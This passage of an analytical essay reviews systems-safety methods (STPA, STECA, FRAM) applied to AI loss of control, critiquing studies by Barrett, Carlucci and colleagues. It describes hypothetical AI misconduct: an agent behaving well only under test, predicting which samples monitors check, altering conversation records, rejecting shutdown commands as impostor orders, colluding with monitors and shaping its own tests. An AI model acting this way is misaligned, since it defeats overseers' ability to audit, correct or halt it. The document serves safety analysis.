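Wisakanto and colleagues reply that decision-makers don't need precision when the stakes are this high. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 500 million deaths is 50,000 expected deaths, and an estimate ten times lower would still justify action. They think the main value of assessing such risks comes from working through the pathways. The expected-deaths argument is a good reason to pay attention to loss of control, but it gives little help in choosing between two safeguards, because that choice depends on which one reduces the risk more. It also gives great influence to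 anyone who overestimates small probabilities, like the cautious forecaster Narayanan and Kapoor imagined. If that forecaster refused to go below 1 percent, the figure would rise to 5 million expected deaths.

Another reply is to create the missing evidence in simulations. Because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether a risk score predicts how often models fail in contained scenarios. In these scenarios, models develop their own capabilities beyond authorised limits, undermine rival agents, pursue hidden goals behind obedient output, or cooperate to get around constraints. A score that worked could replace some of the guesswork about whether a model would try to escape. However, it would measure behaviour only in simulation and be little help in judging whether people could regain control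 afterwards.

A developer could put numbers on the steps it can test, such as how often a monitor catches planted examples of bad behaviour, and describe the others in words. Wisakanto and colleagues allow this mixture when a step is new or highly uncertain. The analysis would then give no overall probability, which is probably less misleading than giving one calculated by multiplying three guesses.

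### Losses on the scale of a society

The critics' hardest case was a safety constraint on a whole society. Wisakanto and colleagues come close to it with their top severity level, but their example of a pathway to societal harm goes only from advanced reasoning to the use of a security flaw, then to disruption of critical infrastructure, and then to harm to society, leaving out regulators, courts and voters. Anthropic's pathways end at an intermediate outcome, such as an unauthorised deployment, that could set up a later catastrophe.

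"Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control" includes these institutions in its control structure. The essay takes its main title from Leveson's best-known book, and its writer modelled loss-of-control risk at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024. An AI agent and its user are at the bottom of the structure. Above them are research and development, deployment and monitoring, and company leadership. At the top is "society", which includes regulators, courts, insurers and public associations.

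The essay covers four functions of every controller: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. These correspond roughly to Dobbe's four conditions for control. A company that deploys an agent senses its behaviour through logs, so false logs would hide that behaviour from the company. A regulator may receive good information but lack the staff to interpret it, or lobbyists may influence its decisions. The public may understand a danger and want to act, but have lost the economic or political power to do so.

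The essay's most useful idea is that AI can affect every level that is supposed to control it. AI-generated propaganda could weaken democratic debate, and AI-assisted lobbying could weaken regulators. Automated research could leave fewer people in a company to notice a problem or blow the whistle. Each effect makes the next breach easier, so the essay treats loss of control as a self-reinforcing process that may eventually reach a point of no return. Slow regulation makes this worse, since standards can take years to change. The essay also suggests that AI could strengthen oversight, for example by helping investigators trace which system did what.

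The essay provides a control structure for a society-wide catastrophe, but it isn't yet a hazard analysis because it lists no hazards, unsafe control actions or complete loss scenarios. The caption describes the diagram as "ridiculously simplified". The next step would be to choose one command, such as a regulator's order to suspend a deployment, and ask when its absence or delay would be dangerous. One unsafe control action might be that the regulator does not order a suspension while an agent is running outside its developer's control. Possible causes include a company that has not reported the problem, a regulator that cannot interpret the report, and a law that gives the regulator no power to stop the deployment. An analyst could examine that command much as Mylius examined the late shutdown, although gradual scenarios may still have no such command.

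## December 2025: a catalogue of causes that includes misalignment

An analyst using STPA might have to work out how an AI agent could keep running after a regulator orders a company to suspend it. The *STPA Handbook* offers prompts for this search, such as a broken sensor or a controller with false beliefs, but none are specific to AI. In December 2025, Barrett, Bruvere, Fillingham, Vergani and Rhodes published AI-specific prompts in a catalogue of reasons why people might fail to control a system that contains an advanced AI, sorted by the part of the control loop where the problem starts.

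Mylius analysed one agent inside one company. Barrett and colleagues start from a generic loop, so their catalogue has less detail but could apply to many systems. They want researchers to use it as a common structure for discussing loss of control, and engineers responsible for a real system to use it in STPA's fourth step, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words.

### One control loop with an AI inside it

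In the control loop, human controllers, such as employees of a company that provides an AI service, give commands. An actuator carries the commands to the controlled process, which contains the AI, and a sensor carries information back. The commands might change the AI's standing instructions, add a safeguard, bring in a second AI to manage the first, or shut everything down. Two parts of a controller can go wrong, the control algorithm and the process model. For people, the control algorithm is the rules and judgement they use to choose a command, and the process model is their beliefs about what they are controlling.

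Barrett and colleagues describe sixteen loss scenarios in their main text. Five concern the control algorithm:

- Nobody has set safety constraints, or regulators have set ones too vague to turn into operating rules.
- The constraints miss the real dangers, either from the start or because the technology has changed.
- People know that they should restrict the AI or take it offline, but refuse because they depend on it.
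- People drop a safeguard after a quiet period that was only good luck.
- People react too slowly. If the AI acts faster than they can respond, they have to act on predictions of its behaviour, which may be poor.

Any of these could involve an AI with good intentions. The third resembles the late shutdown in Mylius's study, but the December 2025 paper gives a wider range of reasons for it. An organisation may need the revenue, an essential service may stop without the AI, or managers may have staked their reputations on the project.

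They also cite Arrow's impossibility theorem to explain missing constraints. The theorem states that no way of combining people's ranked preferences can meet a short list of fairness conditions all at once. This explanation is weak because every voting system breaks one of those conditions, and legislatures still pass safety laws. Their other reasons, such as governments that disagree about acceptable risk and companies that know more than their regulators, are more convincing.

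In the four scenarios that concern the controlled process, the AI does not carry out a command. It may share its operators' aims and see that the command would cause harm. It may pursue only some of the goals they intended, or rank those goals differently. It may also have separate goals of its own and obey only commands that serve those goals or do not interfere with them. This range is wider than most discussions of misalignment allow, since in the first case disobedience prevents an accident. The authors think the potential for loss of control is lower when people can see and correct the AI's behaviour.

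Only one scenario concerns the actuators and sensors. An AI that has to check who is giving it orders could reject a genuine command by claiming the sender is an impostor. This matters only if the command needs the AI's acceptance, which it doesn't if operators can cut off the AI's computing power by a separate route. The paper also lists ordinary problems here, such as slow or broken connections. It discusses falsified feedback under the controlled process, since the AI would be the source.

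### Misalignment as a flaw in the controllers' beliefs

The other six scenarios concern the process model. According to the *STPA Handbook*, a process model is flawed when it does not match reality. This can happen when the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, or when needed feedback is wrong, does not arrive in time, or was never provided by the system.

An explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how this works without any AI. Leveson (2026) recounts in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that tests had once shown that the catalyst in a reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm it up. The catalyst's composition then changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. Designers and operators thought a runaway reaction was impossible until one destroyed the reactor during a restart in 2014.

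Barrett and colleagues describe advanced AI in the same terms.

| Scenario | What the controllers believe | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly specified goal ("outer misalignment") | Training rewarded the behaviour they wanted | Training rewarded something similar, and their tests could not tell the two apart |
| Wrongly learned goal ("inner misalignment") | The AI pursues the goal they trained it for | Training produced a different goal that looks the same in tests |
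| Good behaviour only under test ("deceptive alignment") | Tests have confirmed that the AI shares their aims | The AI recognises tests, behaves well in them, and pursues its own aims when detection is unlikely |
| Underestimated ability | The safeguards are strong enough for this AI | The AI has gained new abilities, or hid some during testing |
| Overestimated ability | The AI can do the job | It cannot, and the controllers are relying on it |
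| Changed conditions | The AI will behave as it did in training | Its surroundings have changed, it copes badly, and monitoring does not show this |

Suppose a company wants a model to write working code, and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of automatic checks. The goal is wrongly specified, and a model that learns to satisfy the checks will look exactly like one that learns to write working code until someone uses it on a problem the checks do not cover. A goal is wrongly learned when the company rewards the right thing but the model still picks up a different aim. For example, a program that plays a game where the prize always lies at the right-hand end may learn to run right, and will run past the prize if someone moves it.

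In both cases the controllers lack the feedback they need because they have only tested situations in which the two goals lead to the same behaviour. More varied tests could provide it. With deceptive alignment, the tests record the AI's behaviour accurately, but the record misleads because the AI behaves differently elsewhere. The Handbook already covers correct but misleading feedback, using the example of a locked wheel whose sensor reads zero speed on a moving aircraft. Unlike the wheel, a deceptively aligned AI produces the misleading feedback because it is being tested.

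Treating misalignment as a false belief makes it easier to investigate. An engineer can do little with the statement that a model may be misaligned. But if the deployment team believes the model is safe because of a particular set of tests, a colleague can check what those tests would have shown if the belief were false. The Handbook requires this step, because analysts cannot prevent inadequate feedback without knowing why it is inadequate. The analyst also does not have to settle whether the model has goals in any deep sense, only whether it might behave differently from what people predicted.

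The approach also lists deliberate deception and honest error together. Leveson writes that STPA does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes of a loss, since engineers need to remove both. The row on overestimated ability belongs in the table for the same reason, because a weak AI in a job that is too hard for it can do as much damage as a capable one with the wrong aims.

The main disadvantage is that correcting the belief may not remove the danger, because the rest of the control loop must also work. If the operators at Moerdijk had known how the catalyst would react, they could have stopped heating the reactor. But operators who discover that an AI has aims of its own still need a way to stop it, and the AI may have prepared for that.

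A second difficulty is that the AI may change in response to the controllers' attempts to learn about it. If they improve their tests, an AI that recognises tests may recognise the new ones too. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may have a process model of its controllers, while the controllers' own model leaves this out. The Handbook has analysts consider how an adversary could tamper with feedback, but as one additional question at each point in the loop. For an AI that works against its controllers, the analyst would have to ask that question first and return to it after every proposed repair.

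The beliefs may also be incomplete in a way that more feedback cannot fix. Conitzer argues in *Ant-Aligned Humans* that a superintelligent AI is likely to have options that people could not have imagined and that fit human concepts badly. Any example a person could think of would not qualify, so he instead imagines ants trying to make humans serve ants' interests. In STPA's terms, the controllers' process model would lack a variable, and so would the analyst's. The train door team that never considered emergencies had the same problem, but a colleague could have pointed it out.

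### One row, read in both directions

Barrett and colleagues list the causes in a table of more than twenty rows, which readers can follow from effect to cause or from cause to effect. They show both directions for one row, which concerns an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended.

| Step | From effect to cause | From cause to effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phase: operation | Phase: operation |
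| 2 | Hazard: the system breaks safety constraint X | Traits of the AI: outer misalignment, agency, situational awareness |
| 3 | Command: continued operation, or the kill switch | Scenario: the AI has goals its designers did not intend and its controllers do not expect, and it obeys only commands that suit those goals or do not interfere with them |
| 4 | Type of scenario: unsafe control action | Type of cause: flawed process model |
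| 5 | Sub-type: command not given, or given for the wrong length of time | Sub-type: command not given, or given for the wrong length of time |
| 6 | Type of cause: flawed process model | Type of scenario: unsafe control action |
| 7 | Scenario: as in step 3 of the other column | Command: continued operation, or the kill switch |
| 8 | Traits of the AI: outer misalignment, agency, situational awareness | Hazard: the system breaks safety constraint X |

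Agency here means acting autonomously, and situational awareness means an AI's understanding of what it is and where it is, including whether it is being trained or used. An engineer protecting a system would start from the hazard, which keeps the analysis to a manageable size. People who write rules for AI might prefer to start from a trait. They could look up everything situational awareness might cause, then decide whether to limit the trait or protect against its effects.

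The hazard in this row, as in the rest of the table, is a breach of a placeholder, "constraint X". The engineer has to supply the real constraint, so the table cannot help if the first step of the analysis omitted it.

The row also combines two failures that need different repairs. In one, the controllers let the AI run for too long, or never use the kill switch, because they believe it shares their aims. This is an unsafe control action based on a false belief, as the row states. In the other, they correctly use the kill switch, but the AI does not carry out the command. Better testing would help with the first failure, while the second needs a way to stop the AI that does not depend on its obedience.

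The paper's scheme has a separate type for commands that are not carried out, but this row does not use it. The main text discusses the same scenario under the controlled process and links it to commands that are badly executed or not executed at all. An engineer who copied the row as it stands might commission better tests and never examine the kill switch. The row could easily be split in two, and other rows need the same treatment, including the one in which a deceptive AI supplies inaccurate information to the sensors.

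### The agent that monitors chats

Barrett and colleagues tried out the catalogue on an invented case in which a national intelligence agency has legal access to the chat groups of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the conversations and alerts a human officer when it finds signs of a bomb plot. It can use the internet, news feeds and other intelligence, and can interpret nuance and euphemism. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the AI's alerts with information from other sources. They can update the AI, add or remove terms it should react to, or order extra screening.

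The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. One row of the table mentions people harmed by false alarms, but the original list of losses includes neither that harm nor the loss of privacy for innocent people whose messages the AI reads. Since the later steps look only for ways to reach the listed losses, the analysis hardly covers an AI that accuses too many people.

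The authors then describe thirteen scenarios. Sorting them by what the AI does helps to show how many concern loss of control.

| What happens | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People make a mistake or act late | 5 | A controller miscalculates how often the AI misses threats |
| The controllers' picture of the AI goes out of date | 1 | Suspects adopt new code words, and the AI's performance falls unnoticed |
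| The AI departs from its instructions without hiding it | 5 | The AI values privacy and does not flag conversations that would identify people |
| The AI conceals what it is doing | 2 | The AI predicts which conversations the controllers will check and follows instructions only in those |

Most of the mistakes and delays could also happen with a simple keyword-search program. Someone could choose the wrong words, misjudge the error rate, rely on the program too much, or take weeks to approve an update. These are losses of control in STAMP's sense because a safety constraint has failed, but almost everyone else would call them ordinary errors.

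Stricter definitions of loss of control exclude more of the scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a state in which an AI has departed from its authorised limits so far that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. Nobody can reverse an explosion, but that would also be true if a human officer had missed the plot. The AI does not resist being taken out of service in any of the thirteen scenarios. Once the agency realises something is wrong, it can switch the agent off and go back to using people.

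*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a later study that shares an author with this one, has a more flexible test for AI agents inside a developer. It counts ordinary faults only if they plausibly contribute to people's inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time. Faults in the intelligence agency example pass this test easily, since even the miscalculated error rate weakens the audit. A more useful test would count a fault only if it leaves people less able to notice or correct the next one. Growing dependence on the AI and both cases of concealment would then count, but a late update to the list of code words would not. By this standard, most of the example's scenarios involve error or disobedience, and a few are loss of control.

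The two cases of concealment also lead to clear requirements. In one, the AI agent knows how the controllers choose their samples, and in the other it alters the record of a conversation to make its decision look correct. The agency could keep the sampling method from the agent and store the original conversations where the agent cannot change them. The agency's other sources of information about bomb plots would also expose missed threats, provided the agent does not filter those too.

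A disobedient agent is a harder case. In one scenario, the AI finds patterns that predict a bomb plot better than the controllers' chosen terms, so it stops flagging some conversations that contain those terms. The controllers notice and force it to comply, which makes a missed threat more likely. In another, it stops flagging a certain group because misinformation has persuaded it that the group is harmless. If the AI did not hide this second decision, the controllers would see conversations that should have produced an alert and did not, just as in the first scenario. They should trust the AI in the first scenario and overrule it in the second, but they cannot tell from the feedback which applies. Requiring the agent to report its disagreement and keep following the instruction until someone decides would help, unless the agent lies about its reasons.

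Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, and many rows of their general table fitted the case. That isn't strong evidence, because they wrote the table and invented the agency, so they could give the AI in the story whatever trait a row required. A better test would be to give the table to engineers with a real system and compare their scenarios with those of colleagues who used only the Handbook. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their framework is better than the alternatives, and they did not compare it with any.

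### What the study leaves out

The authors consider only human controllers who do not rely on AI advice. In the company that Mylius analysed, two AI monitors rate the agent's work before a person sees it, so the study's control loop would need additions to fit that company. The authors also leave out malicious people, interactions between separate systems, and cooperation between AI agents, whether inside the controlled process or across systems. The catalogue therefore does not cover a monitor colluding with the agent it watches.

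They cover only the period when the system is in use, but the six false beliefs mostly begin earlier, when developers choose what to reward and which tests to run. An operator can learn from the table that the developers' tests may have missed a wrong goal. The commands that could have prevented it, such as changing the reward or refusing to release the model, belong to a control loop that they have not yet analysed. Their key to the table lists design, development, deployment, updates and decommissioning as separate phases, and they propose analysing these in future work.

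The catalogue lists misalignment as a cause throughout but offers no method for giving an AI the right goals. None of the sixteen scenarios involves an AI that improves itself or builds its successor. The closest case is a process model that becomes outdated after an update or after the AI learns on the job. If a system kept improving itself, the controllers' beliefs about it could be out of date almost as soon as they formed them.

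Management and regulation appear only as the source of safety constraints, which is a serious omission for the slower kinds of loss of control. In the essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which takes its title from Leveson's book, a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute argues that AI could act on every level that is supposed to control it, for example through lobbying or propaganda. In the single loop, regulators may fail to set a constraint because the technology moves too fast, but the diagram cannot show the AI causing that failure.

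Barrett and colleagues do discuss gradual decline within the loop. They follow Leveson's view that controls often weaken over time, as people grow complacent or their beliefs go out of date, until an event exposes several weaknesses at once. Investigators who address only that event leave the other weaknesses in place. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review of every change, and they treat the absence of such procedures as an early warning in itself. The Moerdijk accident also had warning signs, since the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions happened to prevent an explosion.

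### Whether weaker minds already control stronger ones

The most basic doubt about applying STPA to AI is whether a control loop can describe people overseeing something more intelligent than themselves. Barrett and colleagues reply that engineers have already used STPA on such cases. In their example, a chief executive is less intelligent than an organisation of thousands of people but still controls it through layers of managers. They add that people, like AI systems, have inscrutable neural networks, know their situation and sometimes deceive their superiors.

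An organisation is more capable than its chief executive mainly because it has more workers and specialists. It is not clearly better at thinking about a single problem. A company that had to win a difficult strategy game would hire the best player it could find and play about as well as that player. Each manager also supervises people of roughly similar ability, so the chief executive never has to judge work that no human understands. The chief executive also has allies in the organisation, because some employees will have reasons to report a colleague's misconduct and are as clever as that colleague.

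Two other analogies remove these advantages. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of a fast-growing company. Almost a year passes for the company during the executive's week, so a weekly report describes events that are long over. Aguirre argues that this difference in speed, together with limited information and diverging goals, makes control tenuous at best. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes a comparison by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, who likens people training much smarter systems to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no real adult allies. The child can reward adults only on the basis of what an eight-year-old understands.

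Barrett and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that speed, optimisation pressure and the scale of possible deception may make AI a different kind of problem. Which analogy fits better depends on whether the controllers would have sources of information that are independent of the AI and capable enough to understand it. Other AI systems might be such sources if people had good reason to trust them. In a company that has replaced most of its researchers with copies of one model, the chief executive's position would be closer to the child's.

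Real organisations also support the argument less well than they first appear to. At BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, assessments found that staff felt discouraged from reporting safety problems to their superiors, according to Leveson. The Dutch authorities relied on Shell to identify its own shortcomings at Moerdijk, and their annual inspections mostly checked that the right documents existed. In both cases the people in charge depended on the organisation below them for information and did not get what they needed, even though no superintelligence was involved.

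The comparison shows that analysts can draw a control structure in which the controllers know less than the system they control. The authors used it to make this point when justifying their choice of method. The comparison provides no evidence that the controllers would succeed.

### Analysing a system that nobody can control

Barrett and colleagues also consider the possibility that some future systems, such as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, cannot be controlled at all. No effective control structure would then exist for analysts to model. They answer that trying to model one could still be worthwhile, because it might show designers that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. Dobbe had similarly suggested using system safety to decide whether an AI belongs in a given role.

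For a particular design and a particular hazard, the argument can work. Take a fast-acting AI that people must be able to stop before it does irreversible harm. They can do so only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to cause the harm

Suppose, for illustration, that an alert takes five minutes, a decision ten and the shutdown one, while the AI could complete the harm in two. Human operators would then act too late, however well trained or diligent they were. The designers would need an automatic stop that they can trust, or much tighter limits on what the AI can do. If neither is available, they have a clear reason to abandon the design.

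This conclusion applies to one design. A different design might pass, and a company under pressure would look for one, perhaps by adding a safeguard that exists mainly on paper. To show that a whole class of AI systems is uncontrollable, analysts would need an argument that holds for every possible set of controls. STPA does not provide one, because its output is a list of ways the controls in one particular structure could fail.

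An analysis that finds no insoluble problem is even harder to interpret. Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards. The systems that worry people most are those whose actions nobody can foresee, so analysts may well miss the scenarios that would reveal the danger, and their tables would then make the system look manageable. STPA may well demonstrate that control is impossible when people can imagine how a system would fail, but analysts studying a system far beyond human understanding are more likely to produce false reassurance, unless they treat their inability to predict its behaviour as a reason to stop.

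Leveson warns that when engineers leave safety analysis until most of the design is complete, they face very strong pressure not to find a major problem. A finding that a system should not be built has to come before it is built. Barrett and colleagues restrict their catalogue to the operating phase, but analysts could work through that phase on paper before training begins, and the argument succeeds only if they do.

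The decision would also belong to executives, investors and governments, who choose whether to develop the AI. The study leaves them out, since the controllers in its loop are the people who operate the AI. The catalogue does explain why these decision-makers might ignore the finding. In one of its scenarios, controllers know they should act but are too dependent on the AI to do so.

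## June 2026: three systems methods applied to one coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a workshop paper by Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, investigates who has the authority to stop a model if an AI company decides it should not be running. Developers' documents mention the power to pause a model, but the researchers could not find out from the public record who holds it.

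Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to a coding agent that a developer uses internally, with access to the company's own code and infrastructure. They assembled a generic company from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from laws, and from research on AI control, so the study doesn't show that any particular developer has a particular weakness. They assume that the company already takes sensible precautions, and they ask what could still go wrong. The company secures its models against theft, uses AI monitors to read the agent's work, has people review the code, and runs at least some agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach.

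They count control as lost once people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Speed is part of this definition, so a working stop button does not give people control if the harm is complete before anyone can press it.

The first method, STECA, checks whether a written plan assigns every necessary task to someone. The second, STPA, identifies commands that could be unsafe, and the third, FRAM, identifies safeguards that weaken even when everyone does their job. The authors do not use quantified risk models because they have no record of catastrophic losses of control from which to estimate probabilities.

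### A plan with missing controllers

*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, develops Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) for projects that do not yet have a detailed design. At that stage engineers usually have only a concept of operations, a prose description of who will do what. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 80 percent of the decisions affecting safety at this stage, when changes are still cheap.

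An analyst goes through the text and asks whether each thing it describes acts as a controller, an actuator, a controlled process or a sensor. The answers go into a control structure, which the analyst then checks in three ways:

- Someone must be responsible for every safety constraint, and that person's other duties must not conflict with it.
- Every controller needs a goal, a way to act and feedback.
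- Controllers who share a process must have consistent beliefs about it and must not give it contradictory commands.

Fleming and Leveson tried this on a plan for American air traffic in which aircraft would follow computed paths through space and time. Controllers would have to keep aircraft apart and also keep each one on its path. These duties conflict when a path leads toward another aircraft, so Fleming and Leveson derived a requirement that separation take precedence in every procedure, algorithm and display. An earlier analysis of the same plan, by a conventional method, had recorded the cause of one hazard as "human error". The comparison comes from the inventors of STECA, but the precedence rule is clearly more useful to a designer.

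AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's rules for AI developers. They drew 21 control relationships from this text, each with a controller, a command, a process and a feedback channel. If the sources did not mention a practice, they treated the omission as a finding, unless the practice was so universal in the industry that its omission did not suggest it was absent.

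They recorded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and code review, where the remaining questions mostly concern quantities, such as whether a half-hour delay before human review is short enough. The documents contain much less about who sets policy. The table shows the six relationships for which the authors marked the controller or the feedback as absent.

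| Command | Controller | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on what the agent may access | Absent | Absent |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write the quarterly summaries for California | Absent | Absent |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model when confidence in it drops | Absent | Absent |
| Report incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats | Absent | The incident itself |
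| Decide how far to scale up models and their use | Executive-level safety officer | Absent |
| Allow temporary deployment before an audit is complete | Executive-level safety officer | Absent |

The authors stress that a company may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly. It could easily have done so for the power to pause a model, but outsiders cannot check. They find the lack of public information more striking for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because California law requires these and outsiders would expect to be able to verify them.

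They also report that the documents identify an officer who can expand a deployment before its audit is complete, but nobody who can scale one back. Their table weakens this finding, since it gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Still, nobody has a stated duty to pause a running model quickly when something looks wrong. The incident responses they found in public sources include security patches and reversing the damage, but not stopping the model.

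Another gap is that the documents describe what the agent's automatic safeguards enforce, such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the rules for them. Suppose a team gives the agent one extra permission each week. Each may look harmless, and because reviewers check changes one at a time, nobody may notice how much the total has grown.

In a second pass, the authors compared their derived requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and labelled each requirement evidenced, violated or unknown. They do not report how many received each label, so the published results show what the documents leave out but very little about what companies do.

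### Seven commands and 22 unsafe control actions

For the STPA, the authors list six losses and concentrate on two. One is the loss of intellectual property, which was Mylius's subject. The other is the loss of human agency or control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. They identify eight hazards:

- H-1: the agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- H-2: its output enters the company's systems without effective independent checks.
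- H-3: important monitoring data reach people only after automated filtering.
- H-4: the safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy.
- H-5: the agent has a task beyond those it has been validated for.
- H-6: the agent works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene.
- H-7: the agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it.
- H-8: the company's systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown.

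All four of Mylius's published hazards describe misbehaviour by the agent, while most of the hazards here describe the company's own arrangements. H-8 also treats the inability to shut a model down as a hazard from the start, so analysts can look for its causes in the later steps.

The control structure has three controllers: a software engineer who uses the agent, a safety and security oversight team, and the agent itself. The agent is a controlled process when the engineer instructs it, and a controller when it changes the codebase. The three controllers have seven commands in total.

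| Controller | Command | Unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Stop one running copy of the agent | 4 | Does not stop it when it no longer responds |
| Engineer | Instruct it by chat | 4 | Corrects it only after it has done the task badly |
| Engineer | Change its permissions | 3 | Leaves it with permissions it does not need |
| Oversight team | Stop one running copy | 3 | Stops it after it has produced harmful output |
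| Oversight team | Replace its output with a trusted model's | 2 | Does not replace harmful output |
| Agent | Write code | 4 | Writes code after the engineer has told it to stop |
| Agent | Run commands on the computer | 2 | Runs commands outside its task |

None of the 22 is of STPA's fourth type, a command continued too long or stopped too soon. That makes sense for stopping a copy of the agent, which is a single act. But the oversight team could go back to the agent's own output before the problem was fixed, or switch to the trusted model too late, and the table includes neither mistake.

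A more important omission from the STPA is the power to pause or restrict the model throughout the company. STECA showed that this power has no named owner, but both stop commands in the STPA apply to a single copy of the model, so the STPA does not examine when a missing or late company-wide pause would be dangerous. The paper recommends running STECA first, although its own analysis ran the three methods in parallel. Running STECA first would probably have brought the pause into the STPA.

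### A stop command that comes too late

The unsafe control action that the authors discuss in most detail is the oversight team stopping the agent only after it has produced dangerous or harmful output. Read literally, this definition makes almost every stop late, because monitors have to see harmful output before anyone can react to it. A more useful deadline would be the moment the output starts to do damage, such as when it enters the shared codebase.

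One cause they give is procedural delay. The team correctly recognises that it should stop the agent, but the company takes so long to approve the command that it comes too late to help. For example, two managers might have to approve it while one is on a flight. Like Mylius's late shutdown, this belongs to class 1 in Thomas's scheme, an unsafe decision despite correct feedback. Here, though, everyone may agree that the agent should stop, and the company could solve the problem by letting whoever is on duty stop it first and explain afterwards.

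The other cause is delayed feedback, which is class 2. A warning exists, but it waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team. Public sources put human review about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, and describe agents working for hours or even a day at a time. If an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour session, and the monitors read the session only when it ends, the oversight team would learn of the change about seven and a half hours later. The companies also use sandboxes or automatic blocking for the most autonomous work, which may prevent some such changes, but the authors note that nobody had evaluated these controls against the developer's own list of risk pathways.

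A faster approval procedure would barely shorten those seven and a half hours, and faster monitoring would not produce a decision while the manager is absent. The paper links the late stop to two other causes. A warning can be buried among routine messages, or automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code by the time the stop command arrives. In the second case the damage continues after the agent stops, so the company also needs to hold changes back for a while or be able to reverse them.

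The paper does not link the late stop to H-6, the hazard that the agent works faster than its overseers can react, although all four causes concern speed. Its table links the late stop to H-1, H-2 and H-4, and its main text gives only H-4. H-6 is linked to just two of the 22 unsafe control actions, both of them the agent's own, and to none of the four in which a person gives a command too late.

This matters because the requirements come from the hazards. The constraint for H-6 is that oversight must be faster than the agent, or else the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output. An engineer who followed the links from the late stop would reach the constraint for H-4, which is to match the safeguards to the model's abilities, and might miss the more specific instruction to slow the agent down.

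Several of the eight hazards are weaknesses in the safeguards, which the *STPA Handbook* would treat as causes. Slow oversight could be left out of the hazards linked to the late stop, because it is a cause of the late stop and an unsafe control action should be linked to the hazards it leads to. But the same reasoning would remove H-1, since stopping an agent late does not give it extra permissions. A hazard such as "harmful changes by the agent are spreading through the company's systems" would apply directly to most of the late commands.

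### When nothing fails

Every scenario so far contains a command that goes wrong. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is for situations where no single step goes wrong. Analysts list the activities in the work and describe each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Two activities are connected when the output of one feeds into an aspect of the other, such as its input or control. The analysts then consider how much each output normally varies and what happens if several vary in the same direction at once. For example, a passenger could be hurt if a driver brakes a little late at a crowded platform and the doors close slightly fast, even though each of these is within normal limits.

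Carlucci and colleagues model six activities. The developer works with the agent, the agent writes code, the company checks the code and adds it to the codebase, and monitors review the agent's work. In the background, the company provides computing resources and sets the policies. The analysis produced four patterns.

The first is correlated drift. Company policies govern all four main activities, and people adjust those policies for sensible reasons. They grant exceptions to the permission rules and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the agent produces more code. The same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and growing trust in the agent, are behind all of this, so these controls all tend to loosen.

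Suppose, as an invented example, that human review, automated tests and monitoring each miss one harmful change in ten, independently of each other. Then one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each loosens until it misses three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get through. A manager looking at any one safeguard would see a moderate decline, even though 27 times as many harmful changes now get past all three. The increase would be larger if the shared pressures also made the safeguards miss the same changes.

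The second pattern, codebase saturation, is a feedback loop. The agent reads the existing code before each task, and its own work becomes part of the code it reads next time. Suppose it tends to omit a security check that it regards as redundant. At first the tests catch the omission. Months later the agent has written many of the tests itself, reviewers are used to its style, and the missing check looks normal. The agent has now influenced the standards used to judge it, which is hazard H-7. In the STPA table, H-7 appears beside only one unsafe control action, in which the agent writes harmful code. Codebase saturation doesn't require anyone to give an unsafe command at any particular moment, so FRAM did find something that STPA had not.

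The other two patterns are less gradual. A new model can replace the old one overnight, while the monitors are still calibrated to the old model. Even careful reviewers may confirm the agent's explanation of its code instead of checking the code if they read the explanation first.

The authors suggest that regulators detect this kind of weakening by asking companies for regular figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies would publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

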